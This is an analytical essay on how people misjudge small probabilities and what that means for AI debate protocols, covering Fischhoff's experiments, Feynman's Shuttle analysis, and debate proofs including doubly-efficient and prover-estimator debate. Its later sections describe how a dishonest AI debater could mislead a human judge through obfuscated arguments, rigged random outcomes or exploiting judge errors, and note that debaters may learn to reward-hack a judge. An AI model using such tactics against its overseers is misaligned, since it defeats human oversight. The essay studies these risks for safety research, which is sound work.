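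The errors remained when people didn't have to answer with a number. Fischhoff asked another group to colour in three spinners so that a player, who won only if all three landed on black, would have a given chance of winning. For a 25 per cent chance, they should have blackened 63 per cent of each spinner, but on average they blackened a little under 40 per cent, which gives only about a 6 per cent chance. Someone who judged in the same way how reliable each step of an argument needs to be would set the target much too low.

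A long argument fails if any of its steps fails, and people also misjudged the chance that at least one of several events would happen. Volunteers looked at 12 single spinners with black sectors ranging from 0.2 to 84 per cent. Their estimates for the separate spinners implied a 99.6 per cent chance that at least one arrow would stop on black, but when Fischhoff asked for that chance directly, the average answer was 67 per cent. They underestimated how unlikely it was that no arrow would stop on black, even though the average number they expected, about four, was close to correct.

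More realistic events made little difference. Another 115 people judged the chance that a landfill would leak, that the chemicals would reach someone and that the person would fall ill. About half mostly followed the rule, whether the person at risk was a stranger or themselves. Forty-three of them then made up their own events, such as a football result or a spell of rain, and judged three together. In 42 per cent of cases they rated the combination as more likely than its least likely part. Those who broke the rule in one task tended to break it in the other, so the problem seems to be that some people don't know the rule.

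Fischhoff suggests several psychological reasons for such errors. A coherent story is persuasive, its one unlikely link doesn't stand out, and people may start from the probability of the first event and adjust it too little. He advises experts to tell people a low probability directly instead of giving them the component probabilities to combine. People can still split a rare event into a tree of conditions, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose, if they use a calculator to multiply the probabilities.

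Nobody in these experiments judged an argument with 1,000 steps, and the spinners were independent by design. Still, people who have trouble combining three chances are unlikely to guess that 1,000 steps, each 99.9 per cent likely to hold, have only a 37 per cent chance of all holding.

### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Even a correct multiplication can give the wrong probability if the reasoning behind it is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe, its full probability is

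P(X) = P(X given sound) × P(sound) + P(X given flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument looks excellent and has only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. Nobody knows how large the risk is if the argument is flawed, but suppose it is one in a hundred. The second half of the formula is then 1/100 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, and the first half adds only about one in a billion. The catastrophe would then be about 10,000 times as likely as the report stated. Ord and colleagues, in their own example, put the risk under a flawed argument at one in a thousand, which gives a total of just over one in a million.

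The report's figure hardly affects either result. If it had been one in a trillion, the first answer would still be about 1 in 100,000. In a more extreme example, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. A mistake somewhere in the physics is so much more likely that it hardly matters whether the exponent is −40 or −20.

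Cook (2010), in *probability a number is prime*, raises a similar question about computing. A program can test whether a 200-digit number is prime using a method with a small chance of error, and the calculated chance that a number which passes is not prime might be less than 1 in 10⁵⁰. Cook asks whether such a figure is believable. A bug in the program or a fault in the processor is surely much more likely than that. Ord and colleagues mention an arithmetic fault in Intel's Pentium chip that affected three to five million processors in 1993.

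The rate at which careful arguments are flawed is hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues report that medical journals in one large database had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers. Under a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite studies in which hospital staff got about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. People who assess risks are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check, but are unlikely to be many orders of magnitude more reliable than hospital staff. Ord and colleagues therefore consider one in a thousand a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a simple calculation.

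Rates of retraction and arithmetic error are at best a rough guide to how often arguments are flawed, because many serious flaws never lead to a retraction and many arithmetic errors don't change the conclusion. These rates are good reason to doubt a figure like one in a billion, but they don't measure the probability that a particular argument is flawed.

Some flaws are also much harder to find than a slip in arithmetic, because checking the calculation again does not reveal them. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant theory and expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7.

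Ord and colleagues apply the formula to the RHIC, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States. Its safety report relied on a calculation that the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. The argument needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed. The total risk could then stay below two in a billion only if the chance of disaster, if the argument was flawed, was less than about 1 in 1.5 million.

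A safety argument's reassuring conclusion can be true even if the argument is flawed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the RHIC argument in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. The argument treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is. After correcting for this, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original figure.

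Ord and colleagues argue that if a calculation that puts a risk at one in a billion is flawed, the true risk is more likely to be higher than lower, because nearly any other value would be higher. If a claim is calculated to be 99.9999 per cent likely, a possible flaw can easily lower that figure but can hardly raise it.

Further analysis can help a lot even though nobody can ever remove the chance of a flaw, because a second argument may have flaws that are independent of the first one's. If each then has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in a million. Mangano and a colleague used several arguments in their safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes would quickly decay, and that if black holes didn't decay and were dangerous, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still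 see.

The formula also applies to the paper that proposes it. Ord and colleagues calculate that even a reader who thinks the paper is 90 per cent likely to be wrong should raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million. The weakest part of their method is P(X given flawed). They admit to having very little idea what value to use for it, and choosing one in a hundred instead of one in a thousand makes the final probability ten times as high.

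### The Space Shuttle

NASA managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman tried to find out why the estimates were so far apart in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the 1986 Challenger accident. He noted that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

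Past experience supported the engineers. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets, and that great care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew. They said the chance of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0", but Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it should be.

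Opinions were just as divided about the main engines alone.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made his own estimate from the engines' record. They had run for about 250,000 seconds, equal to 500 missions, and had failed seriously about 16 times. Only three of those failures were in the second half of that running time, since engineers had fixed many early problems. He guessed that at least one more surprise would occur in the next 250,000 seconds, a probability of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. His estimate didn't include problems that engineers knew about but had not solved.

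Plous notes in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that NASA lost Challenger on the shuttle's 25th mission. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 22 per cent. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was 1 in 4,000, so a loss was almost 900 times as likely under the engineers' estimate. Feynman spoke to many of the engineers after the accident, and it may have made them more pessimistic, but the long record of rocket failures also supported the higher figure.

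The 24 missions before that were weak evidence of safety, because they could rule out only a risk above about 12 per cent. Officials nevertheless relied on earlier successes, even when hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets on those flights. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a cut would make a ring fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings should not have eroded at all. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so it could easily go deeper the next time.

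Allowing for the chance that its argument was flawed would have raised management's estimate of the risk. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of management's reasoning, and thought the engineers were right if it was wrong, should have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, a hundred times management's estimate.

Feynman offered two explanations for NASA managers' estimate that a Space Shuttle flight had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure. The managers might have wanted to assure the government of success so that it would keep funding them, or they might have sincerely believed the number because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Training in calibration might have helped if they believed it, but not if they only needed to appear confident.

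### Whether more than 99.99 per cent is ever warranted

Some extremely small probabilities are reliable. Ord and colleagues point out, citing Yudkowsky, that running a lottery requires correctly predicting chances below one in a million. It is harder to say how sure people can be of something they have worked out for themselves.

In *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can be 99.99 per cent sure that 53 is prime. His test is whether a person could make 10,000 equally confident statements and be wrong only about once. The statements can't all be about prime numbers, and each must require a new way of reaching the answer. Otherwise a person could pass by writing one correct program that prints 10,000 primes, even though the only possible error was in the program.

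Peter de Blanc gives a supporting example in a blog post also called *Infinite Certainty*. In an online chat in 2006, he got someone to promise him $100 if 7 ever turned out not to be prime, and then offered the same deal for larger numbers. The other person, who had been awake since the day before, correctly accepted 12 primes and turned down 27, 33, 39 and 49, but then accepted 51, which is 3 × 17.

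Chris Hallquist replied to Yudkowsky in 2013 that people can be more than 99.99 per cent sure that 53 is prime, because they can check. A number that isn't prime must have a prime factor no larger than its square root. The square root of 53 is less than 8, so only 2, 3, 5 and 7 need to be tried. None of them divides 53, because it is odd, doesn't end in 0 or 5, and falls between consecutive multiples of 3 (51 and 54) and of 7 (49 and 56).

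Hallquist also thinks that Yudkowsky's test gets the logic backwards. Good calibration means that about one in 10,000 such statements should be false. It doesn't require a person who is that sure of one statement to be able to come up with 9,999 others they are equally sure of. On this view, the person in de Blanc's story lost because they got careless.

A careful check can go wrong too. At Ord and colleagues' rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations, there is about a 0.4 per cent chance of a slip in checking four possible factors. If one slip in ten led to a wrong answer, the check would be wrong one time in 2,500, which is too often to justify 99.99 per cent confidence. But many people have independently worked out the first hundred primes, and somebody would probably have noticed a mistake. If this further evidence had even a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, independently of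 the check, the chance that both were wrong would be 1 in 250,000.

Most claims don't have that much support. Another participant in the dispute asked how sure someone could be that 1159 is prime after finding that claim in a single source. The claim is false, because 1159 equals 19 × 61.

Separate lines of evidence can make a person surer of a conclusion than of any one proof. The computer scientist Aaronson wrote in *Incompleteness ex machina* that he might be 99.99999 per cent sure that e + π is irrational, meaning that it can't be written as a fraction, although he couldn't prove it. He explained that a proof would not make him much surer, because it might contain an undiscovered error. He was less sure, at about 98 per cent, of P ≠ NP, a conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly.

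Yudkowsky admits that his intuitions conflict with his test. He would be more alarmed by a device with a known one in a million chance of destroying the world than by the Large Hadron Collider. Yet he doesn't think he could make a million statements as authoritative as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. Ord and colleagues' formula suggests a partial answer. Most mistakes physicists might have made about the collider would not mean that it destroys the Earth, so the claim that it is safe can be more reliable than the arguments for it.

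Hallquist seems right about single statements, because careful checks and independent evidence can justify more than 99.99 per cent confidence. But Yudkowsky's test is closer to a long argument, where someone may have to judge 1,000 steps in a row without getting careless. When Hallquist tried to type out a list of things he was sure of, he soon wrote that 1 + 0 = 10.

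## What debate protocols assume about small errors

Debate is meant to spare the human judge from checking 1,000 steps in a row. Researchers have written several debate protocols, or sets of rules, and proved that each leads to correct answers under certain assumptions. In these proofs, humans only answer yes or no, and an AI debater states any probability the protocol needs.

False certainty in the probabilities people state does not directly affect the proofs. But each proof still requires some quantity to be very close to zero, such as the error in an AI debater's estimates or the chance that the human's verdict is wrong.

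### A verdict on one subclaim

In the original 2018 debate proposal, the judge only has to pick a winner. Irving and colleagues use counting primes to show how this can settle a very large question. Suppose the first debater states how many primes there are up to about a billion and how many are in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, and the second debater points to that half. The first debater then divides that half in the same way. After 30 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

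A person who checked all billion numbers and made one mistake per million would make about 1,000 mistakes. In the debate, the judge checks one number and a few sums. If both debaters play perfectly, the wrong one can win only if the judge makes a mistake in those checks. The judge's error rate therefore has to be low, but the chance of a wrong result doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the argument.

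Debaters choose which question reaches the judge, so the judge's average error rate may understate how often the judge gets that question wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites Voudouris and colleagues as showing that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

In their proof, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a computer program that never makes a mistake. They argue that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' own abilities limit what debate can achieve. They leave it to experiments to find out whether people are above that threshold.

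Many real arguments combine several weak pieces of evidence, and a debater could win unfairly by attacking one piece that nobody claimed was strong. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. The judge might then have to decide whether a stated confidence of 99 per cent was too high, which is much harder than deciding whether a number is prime. Irving and colleagues warn that people often find probabilistic arguments difficult to judge.

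They also left open how to debate a process that involves chance. A dishonest debater could choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the whole sequence is extremely unlikely. For example, it could claim that a fair coin came up heads 20 times in a row. The opponent can't point to a false step, because each toss had a 50 per cent chance of heads, but the chance of the whole run is about one in a million.

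### Rewarding debaters by the judge's confidence

A debater who is about to lose risks nothing by gambling on a misleading argument. To discourage this, Irving and colleagues consider letting the judge give one debater a score from −1 to 1 and the other its negative. They note that it is unclear how to ask people for graded scores. One simple way would be to ask for the probability *p* that a debater is right and give that debater a score of 2*p* − 1.

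Suppose a judge gives a debater a 40 per cent chance of being right. A misleading argument would raise that estimate to 60 per cent one time in four and lower it to 10 per cent the rest of the time. If the judge picks the more likely side, making the argument raises the debater's chance of winning from zero to 25 per cent. If the debater's reward is instead graded by the judge's estimate, making the argument lowers the average reward from −0.2 to −0.55.

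This kind of reward hardly depends on whether the judge can tell tiny probabilities apart. Moving from 99.9 to 99.9999 per cent changes it by only 0.002. If the designers rewarded debaters with the judge's base-10 log-odds instead, the same move would double the reward from 3 to 6, and an answer of 100 per cent would make it infinite. Training would then depend heavily on the numbers that people state least reliably.

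False certainty can undo the benefit of graded scores. Friedman's security officials often answered exactly 0 or 100 per cent. A judge who always did so would in effect give a win-or-lose verdict, and debaters who were losing would again have the same reason to gamble.

Researchers can ignore a judge's confidence even when it is available. In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, the judge was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. The network gave every digit a score, but the winner was the debater whose digit scored higher, regardless of the margin. The network's accuracy was 59.4 per cent with random pixels and 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose the pixels.

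More recent experiments have trained language models to debate, also with AI judges. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that judges answered reading-comprehension questions more accurately after the debaters had trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge decides only whether the final answer is correct. The researchers expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict what they can do.

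### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives a protocol for debating processes that involve chance. Its proofs use a human oracle, a mathematical stand-in for human judgment that answers yes or no to any question. Because people disagree, the oracle can give different answers to the same question, as if it picked a person at random each time and reported that person's answer. A probability in this protocol is therefore the share of people who would say yes, rather than how sure anyone is.

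If everyone always gave the same answer, a simple protocol would work. One debater writes out the whole argument, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and a person checks that step. A single human answer is enough, even if the argument has a million steps.

Once answers vary, tiny differences at each step can add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two ways of summarising a survey. The average answer barely changes if a few people answer wrongly, but one mistake can change whether the number of people who said yes is odd or even. If each of 1,000 people has a one in a thousand chance of answering wrongly, the odd-or-even result will be wrong about 43 per cent of the time. At one in a million, it will be wrong about 0.1 per cent of the time.

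To exclude procedures that are too delicate, they require the procedure to be K-Lipschitz. Let M be the procedure that the debaters claim to have followed, O the human oracle and O′ any other oracle. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input,

|P(M accepts with O) − P(M accepts with O′)| < K × D,

where D is the largest difference between the two oracles' chances of saying yes to any question. For example, suppose K is 1 and the share of people saying yes changes by up to 0.1 percentage points on every question at once. The procedure's chance of accepting then changes by less than 0.1 points. If the procedure accepts only when all of 1,000 separate answers are yes, K can be as high as 1,000, because the doubts about each answer add up.

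The debate goes through the procedure one step at a time:

1. The first debater states the probability that the step comes out as yes, given the earlier steps.
2. Each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part. The step counts as yes if the result is no higher than the stated probability.
3. The second debater can dispute the stated probability, which ends the debate. The verifier, who applies the rules, then puts the question to a sample of people. If the share who say yes is too far from the stated probability, the first debater loses, and otherwise it wins.
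4. If the second debater never disputes a probability, the outcome of the last step decides the debate.

The second rule solves the problem of the 20 heads. The result is truly random as long as one of the two numbers is, so a dishonest debater can't choose a lucky sequence.

The verifier's tolerance and sample size depend on K through d, which the proof sets to 150K, rounded up to a whole number. The first debater loses a dispute if its probability differs from the frequency in the sample by 1/(4d) or more. The sample has 192 d² ln 100 human answers.

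| K | d | Tolerance | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 1/600 | 20 million |
| 2 | 300 | 1/1,200 | 80 million |
| 10 | 1,500 | 1/6,000 | 2 billion |
| 1,000 | 150,000 | 1/600,000 | 20 trillion |

When K is 1, the verifier can't distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million. Suppose a debater says that one person in a million would call a study flawed, when one in a thousand really would. The gap is just under 0.001 and the tolerance is about 0.0017, so the debater wins the dispute. With K at 1, gaps this small can hardly affect the conclusion, even if there is one at every step. Precision matters only for delicate procedures, which have a larger K. Multiplying K by ten cuts the tolerance to a tenth and requires a hundred times as many answers.

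At 30 seconds per answer, even 20 million answers would take one person more than 80 years of working days. But the proof's constants were chosen to make the mathematics work, not to forecast how much work a debate would take. The proof only needs the sample to be misleading less than one time in 50. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the same guarantee with a sixth of the answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a computer-checked version of the proof with different constants, which they recommend trusting if in doubt. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) repeats the original constants.

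A single debate guarantees only that the first debater wins at least 60 per cent of the time if its claim is true and it argues honestly, and at most 40 per cent of the time if the claim is false and its opponent is honest. Taking the majority verdict of about 240 independent debates brings the chance of a wrong verdict below one in a thousand, and about 560 debates bring it below one in a million, but repetition does not correct mistakes that most people would make.

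In this protocol, the AI debaters must judge small differences in probability accurately. The honest debater estimates each probability by simulating human answers. In the proof, it simulates about 50 million answers per step for an argument of 1,000 steps with K at 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be overestimating how well AI systems can predict human judgment.

The human oracle can't be wrong in the usual sense because these proofs treat human judgments as the definition of a correct answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. If 70 per cent of people would overlook a flaw in a study, a debater is right to state 70 per cent. In the paper's own setting, where one AI system argues and a person checks, the guarantees instead depend on two error rates that the user has to supply for each round: how often a check passes a false claim, and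 how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

Doubly-efficient debate requires a debater to write out the whole argument, which may be far too long. The prime-counting debate avoids this by dividing the claim into subclaims and expanding only one in each round. But it works only if the honest debater can tell which subclaim is false.

Beth Barnes described in 2020 how a dishonest debater could exploit this. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes, and a debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the smaller numbers into intervals and says that no interval contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so they know at least one interval contains a factor. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them, so the honest debater can only guess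 which interval to attack.

Guessing fails quickly as the argument gets deeper. If each round has ten subclaims and only one is false, an honest debater who guesses has a one in ten chance of following the flaw to the next round. After ten rounds, its chance of having found the flaw is one in ten billion.

Such obfuscated arguments came up in practice in Barnes's experiments with human debaters. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained with debate is safe. It assumes that the debate protocol avoids obfuscated arguments and that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach people.

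### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the honest debater's task so that it no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim to continue with and labels its estimate too high, too low or about right. The human oracle answers only once, in the last round, when it judges whether the final subclaim is true.

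The prover earns a reward proportional to the size of the estimator's error if it is right about the error's direction, and it loses if it is wrong.

Suppose the prover makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify the false one. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover picks one and challenges that estimate as too low, it gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 the one time in ten that it is false, so its average gain is zero.

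The estimator's errors get smaller as the argument gets deeper. With *q* subclaims, its estimate for a true subclaim is off by 1/q. If the prover divides that subclaim into *q* more, the estimator spreads the error among them, and each new estimate is off by at most about 1/q². With ten subclaims per round, the error falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and reaches one in a million after six rounds. The estimator must be able to use probabilities this small correctly, although the human never sees a reason to state one.

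Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover there is an estimator, needing not much more computing power, whose probabilities the prover can't distinguish from the truth on average. In practice, the prover can use only a few subclaims at a time, because the estimator has to represent every combination of true and false subclaims, about 1,000 for ten subclaims and 10³⁰ for a hundred. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists, and the procedure that constructs it needs the correct answers, so nobody could run it on a hard question. Training would have to find such an estimator in some other way.

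### Stability

The estimator's cautious strategy can also defeat some true arguments. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs all of them. A dishonest estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each a 10 per cent chance of being false. It then gives the true conclusion a probability of zero, although each estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. This is the lottery paradox again, in which each ticket will probably lose but one must win.

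An honest prover therefore needs an argument that small doubts about subclaims can't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ. Suppose the estimator's probability for each subclaim is off by at most δ. The argument is ρ-stable if the resulting probability of the conclusion is then off by at most ρ × δ, whatever connections the estimator assumes between the subclaims.

If the conclusion needs all *q* subclaims and all are true, ρ equals *q*. The estimator can assign each subclaim a probability δ of being false and assume that no two are ever false together. The conclusion then has a *q* × δ chance of being false, the maximum the union bound allows.

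Arguments do better when their conclusions can survive some false subclaims. If a conclusion needs only a majority of nine subclaims, and eight are true, the estimator has to assume that at least four of the true ones are false before the conclusion fails. The same amount of doubt about the subclaims then casts only a quarter as much doubt on the conclusion, and ρ is 8/4 = 2. The table shows ρ and the payoff an honest prover can guarantee itself for different arguments with nine subclaims. That payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the depth of the debate, here ten rounds with the same ρ each time.

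| What the conclusion needs | Subclaims that are true | ρ | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 9 | 9 | 1/31,000,000,000 |
| A majority | 5 | 5 | 1/49,000,000 |
| A majority | 6 | 3 | 1/177,000 |
| A majority | 8 | 2 | 1/2,048 |
| A majority | 9 | 1.8 | 1/643 |

The payoff is so small because a dishonest estimator can divide its error by ρ in each round. Suppose ρ = 2 and the estimator gives a true claim a probability of 50 per cent. To stay consistent, it must be wrong about some subclaim by at least 25 percentage points, then by 12.5 points in the next round, and so on. After ten rounds the error can be as small as 0.05 points, so the estimator may give 99.95 per cent to a subclaim that is certainly true. To make such a small gap worth finding, the protocol doubles the amount at stake in each round.

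The difference between an error rate of one in a thousand and one in a million matters here, even though nobody asks a human for a number. If people wrongly rejected true subclaims of this kind once in a thousand times, the honest prover would lose more from these mistakes in the last round than it gained from the estimator's error, but at once in a million the loss would be very small. The proof doesn't need an error rate for people because it assumes that the oracle is right.

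The theorem's conditions also have to hold on almost every input. The theorem assumes that the prover chooses a strategy first and the estimator then responds as well as it can. If the error parameter ε is 0.01, a prover that plays nearly as well as possible answers more than 95 per cent of questions correctly, provided that it can answer every subclaim in an honest argument and that the argument is stable. Each of these two conditions may fail on at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of the inputs. For ρ = 2 and a depth d of 10, that is about one input in 200,000.

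The conditions must hold for about 99.9995 per cent of inputs to guarantee correct answers on 95 per cent. An honest prover can lose far more on an input where a condition fails than the 1/2,048 it earns on others, so even rare failures could cancel its gains. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need to test about 600,000 inputs without a single failure to confirm such a low failure rate.

### Which arguments are stable

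This protocol is good at checking very large arguments with plenty of spare evidence, but it adds almost nothing when checking a long proof, in which every step must be right. Suppose the prover splits a proof of 1,024 steps in half each round. Both halves must hold, so ρ is 2, and it takes ten rounds to reach a single step. The honest prover's payoff is then 1/2,048, about as small as picking steps at random would give. An argument with eight true subclaims out of nine at every level has the same payoff after ten rounds, but it can rest on about 3.5 billion subclaims at the bottom.

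Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, since anyone should distrust an argument that combines many vague judgments and fails if one of them is slightly off. Their reasoning is persuasive for a review of the scientific literature, but less so for mathematics or software, where a conclusion often depends on every step and the steps are not vague.

An unstable argument makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The honest prover may fail to win with a true claim, but an honest estimator still wins on average against false ones. In comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes therefore argues that the result should not much change anyone's view of the obfuscated arguments problem, because it was always possible to reject every argument that might hide a flaw, and the hard part is accepting the honest ones that look the same. Jacob Pfau, who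 also works on debate, suggests in reply that many people had not known that safety could survive obfuscation, and that the result should matter a lot to them.

Both seem right about different questions. The protocol gives dishonest provers little reason to obfuscate, but it can't distinguish an honest unstable argument from a dishonest one. Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. How much this matters depends on how often true claims have a stable argument. Barnes thinks the human debaters in her experiments might have found more stable arguments if they had relied on independent lines of evidence.

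A prover can make an argument stable by offering many independent pieces of evidence and letting the majority decide, instead of asking the oracle one question. This idea goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. If each piece supports the right answer two times in three, about 85 pieces bring the chance of a wrong majority below one in a thousand, and about 195 bring it below one in a million.

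These figures do not hold if the pieces of evidence share a source of error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that asking the oracle more questions is not enough to confirm independence, and that safety now depends on independence because the majority answer may otherwise be wrong. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent.

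In the informal description of the protocol, the judge also has to decide in each round whether the estimates for the subclaims are consistent with the earlier estimate for the claim they support. Fischhoff's volunteers were very bad at this kind of task even with three spinners. In the formal protocol, a computer instead draws random answers according to the estimator's probabilities and applies an agreed rule. This avoids the problem as long as the debaters can write the rule down.

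### What the 2026 correction changed

The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The mistake was in the definition of stability, which limited how far from the truth the estimator's conditional probabilities could be, meaning the probability of each subclaim given the answers to the ones before it. The new definition applies this kind of limit to the marginal probabilities, meaning how likely each subclaim is overall. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as authors for the new version, found and fixed the error.

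The difference matters when doubts are connected. Suppose nine subclaims are all true, but an estimator assigns a 1 per cent chance to all nine being false together and otherwise expects them all to be true. Its probability for each subclaim is 99 per cent, which is one point too low. But if the first subclaim were false, it would give the second a probability of zero, the largest possible error for a true subclaim. The new condition covers estimators like this one, which the old condition missed.

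The corrected condition is harder to meet. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving described a stable argument as one in which 90 per cent confidence in each subclaim might justify 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion. No argument can guarantee that under the new definition, because the estimator could assume that the subclaims are all false together 10 per cent of the time, which leaves confidence in the conclusion at 90 per cent or less. Even when the conclusion depends on a majority of nine subclaims, all of them true, and ρ is 1.8, confidence in it could fall to 82 per cent.

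Barnes had understood the earlier condition to exclude any argument in which errors can accumulate, including every proof that needs all its steps. The new version lets ρ exceed 1, so it can allow such arguments, but the payoff shrinks with every round.

### A protocol without stated probabilities

Chen, Li, Xun and Brown-Cohen have since found a protocol for the same class of problems in which no debater has to estimate how likely a subclaim is. In the version that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, the first debater labels each subclaim true or false. If the second debater shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, the first debater loses. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that subclaim. A human judges the last subclaim.

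For example, suppose a claim needs the support of a majority of published papers, and the first debater says that two thirds support it. If the claim is false, the debater must have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers. The second debater picks a paper at random from the two thirds, so it has at least a one in four chance of picking a misrepresented one. In general, its chance is at least 1/ρ per round, or 1/ρ^d after *d* rounds.

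This version has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. They hold for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But the resources it needs still grow quickly with depth. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions. To do better, researchers would have to assume something about how people's answers to different questions are related.

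With ρ = 2 and a depth of ten, the second debater has at least a one in 1,024 chance of exposing a lie in any single debate. It would take about 4,700 debates to be 99 per cent sure of exposing it. A human would have to judge the last subclaim in each debate, and the proof assumes that every judgment is correct.

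## What human errors would do to a debate

Real judges sometimes get the last subclaim wrong. The harm depends on how often this happens and whether a debater can choose where it happens.

### Confident mistakes in experiments with human judges

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. Two debaters who knew the story defended different answers and could show the judge short quotations. The judge stated a probability after each round and decided when to stop. In 154 of these debates, judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time. With only one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 74 per cent of the time.

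Judges who were at least 95 per cent sure after a debate should have been wrong at most 5 per cent of the time, but they were wrong 12 per cent of the time. Some of those mistakes may be due to flawed questions, which Michael and colleagues estimate limited even an ideal judge to about 92.5 per cent accuracy. But the judges also had unusually good conditions, since they learned the right answer after every debate and a scoring rule penalised false confidence. In a third of all wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round or just after changing sides, before the debaters could respond.

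For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debates between two AI systems raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while a single AI adviser left it at about 60 per cent. Their Brier score was 0.335 after hearing a single adviser and 0.231 after debates, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50 per cent. With both methods, judges were most overconfident when they were more than 80 per cent sure.

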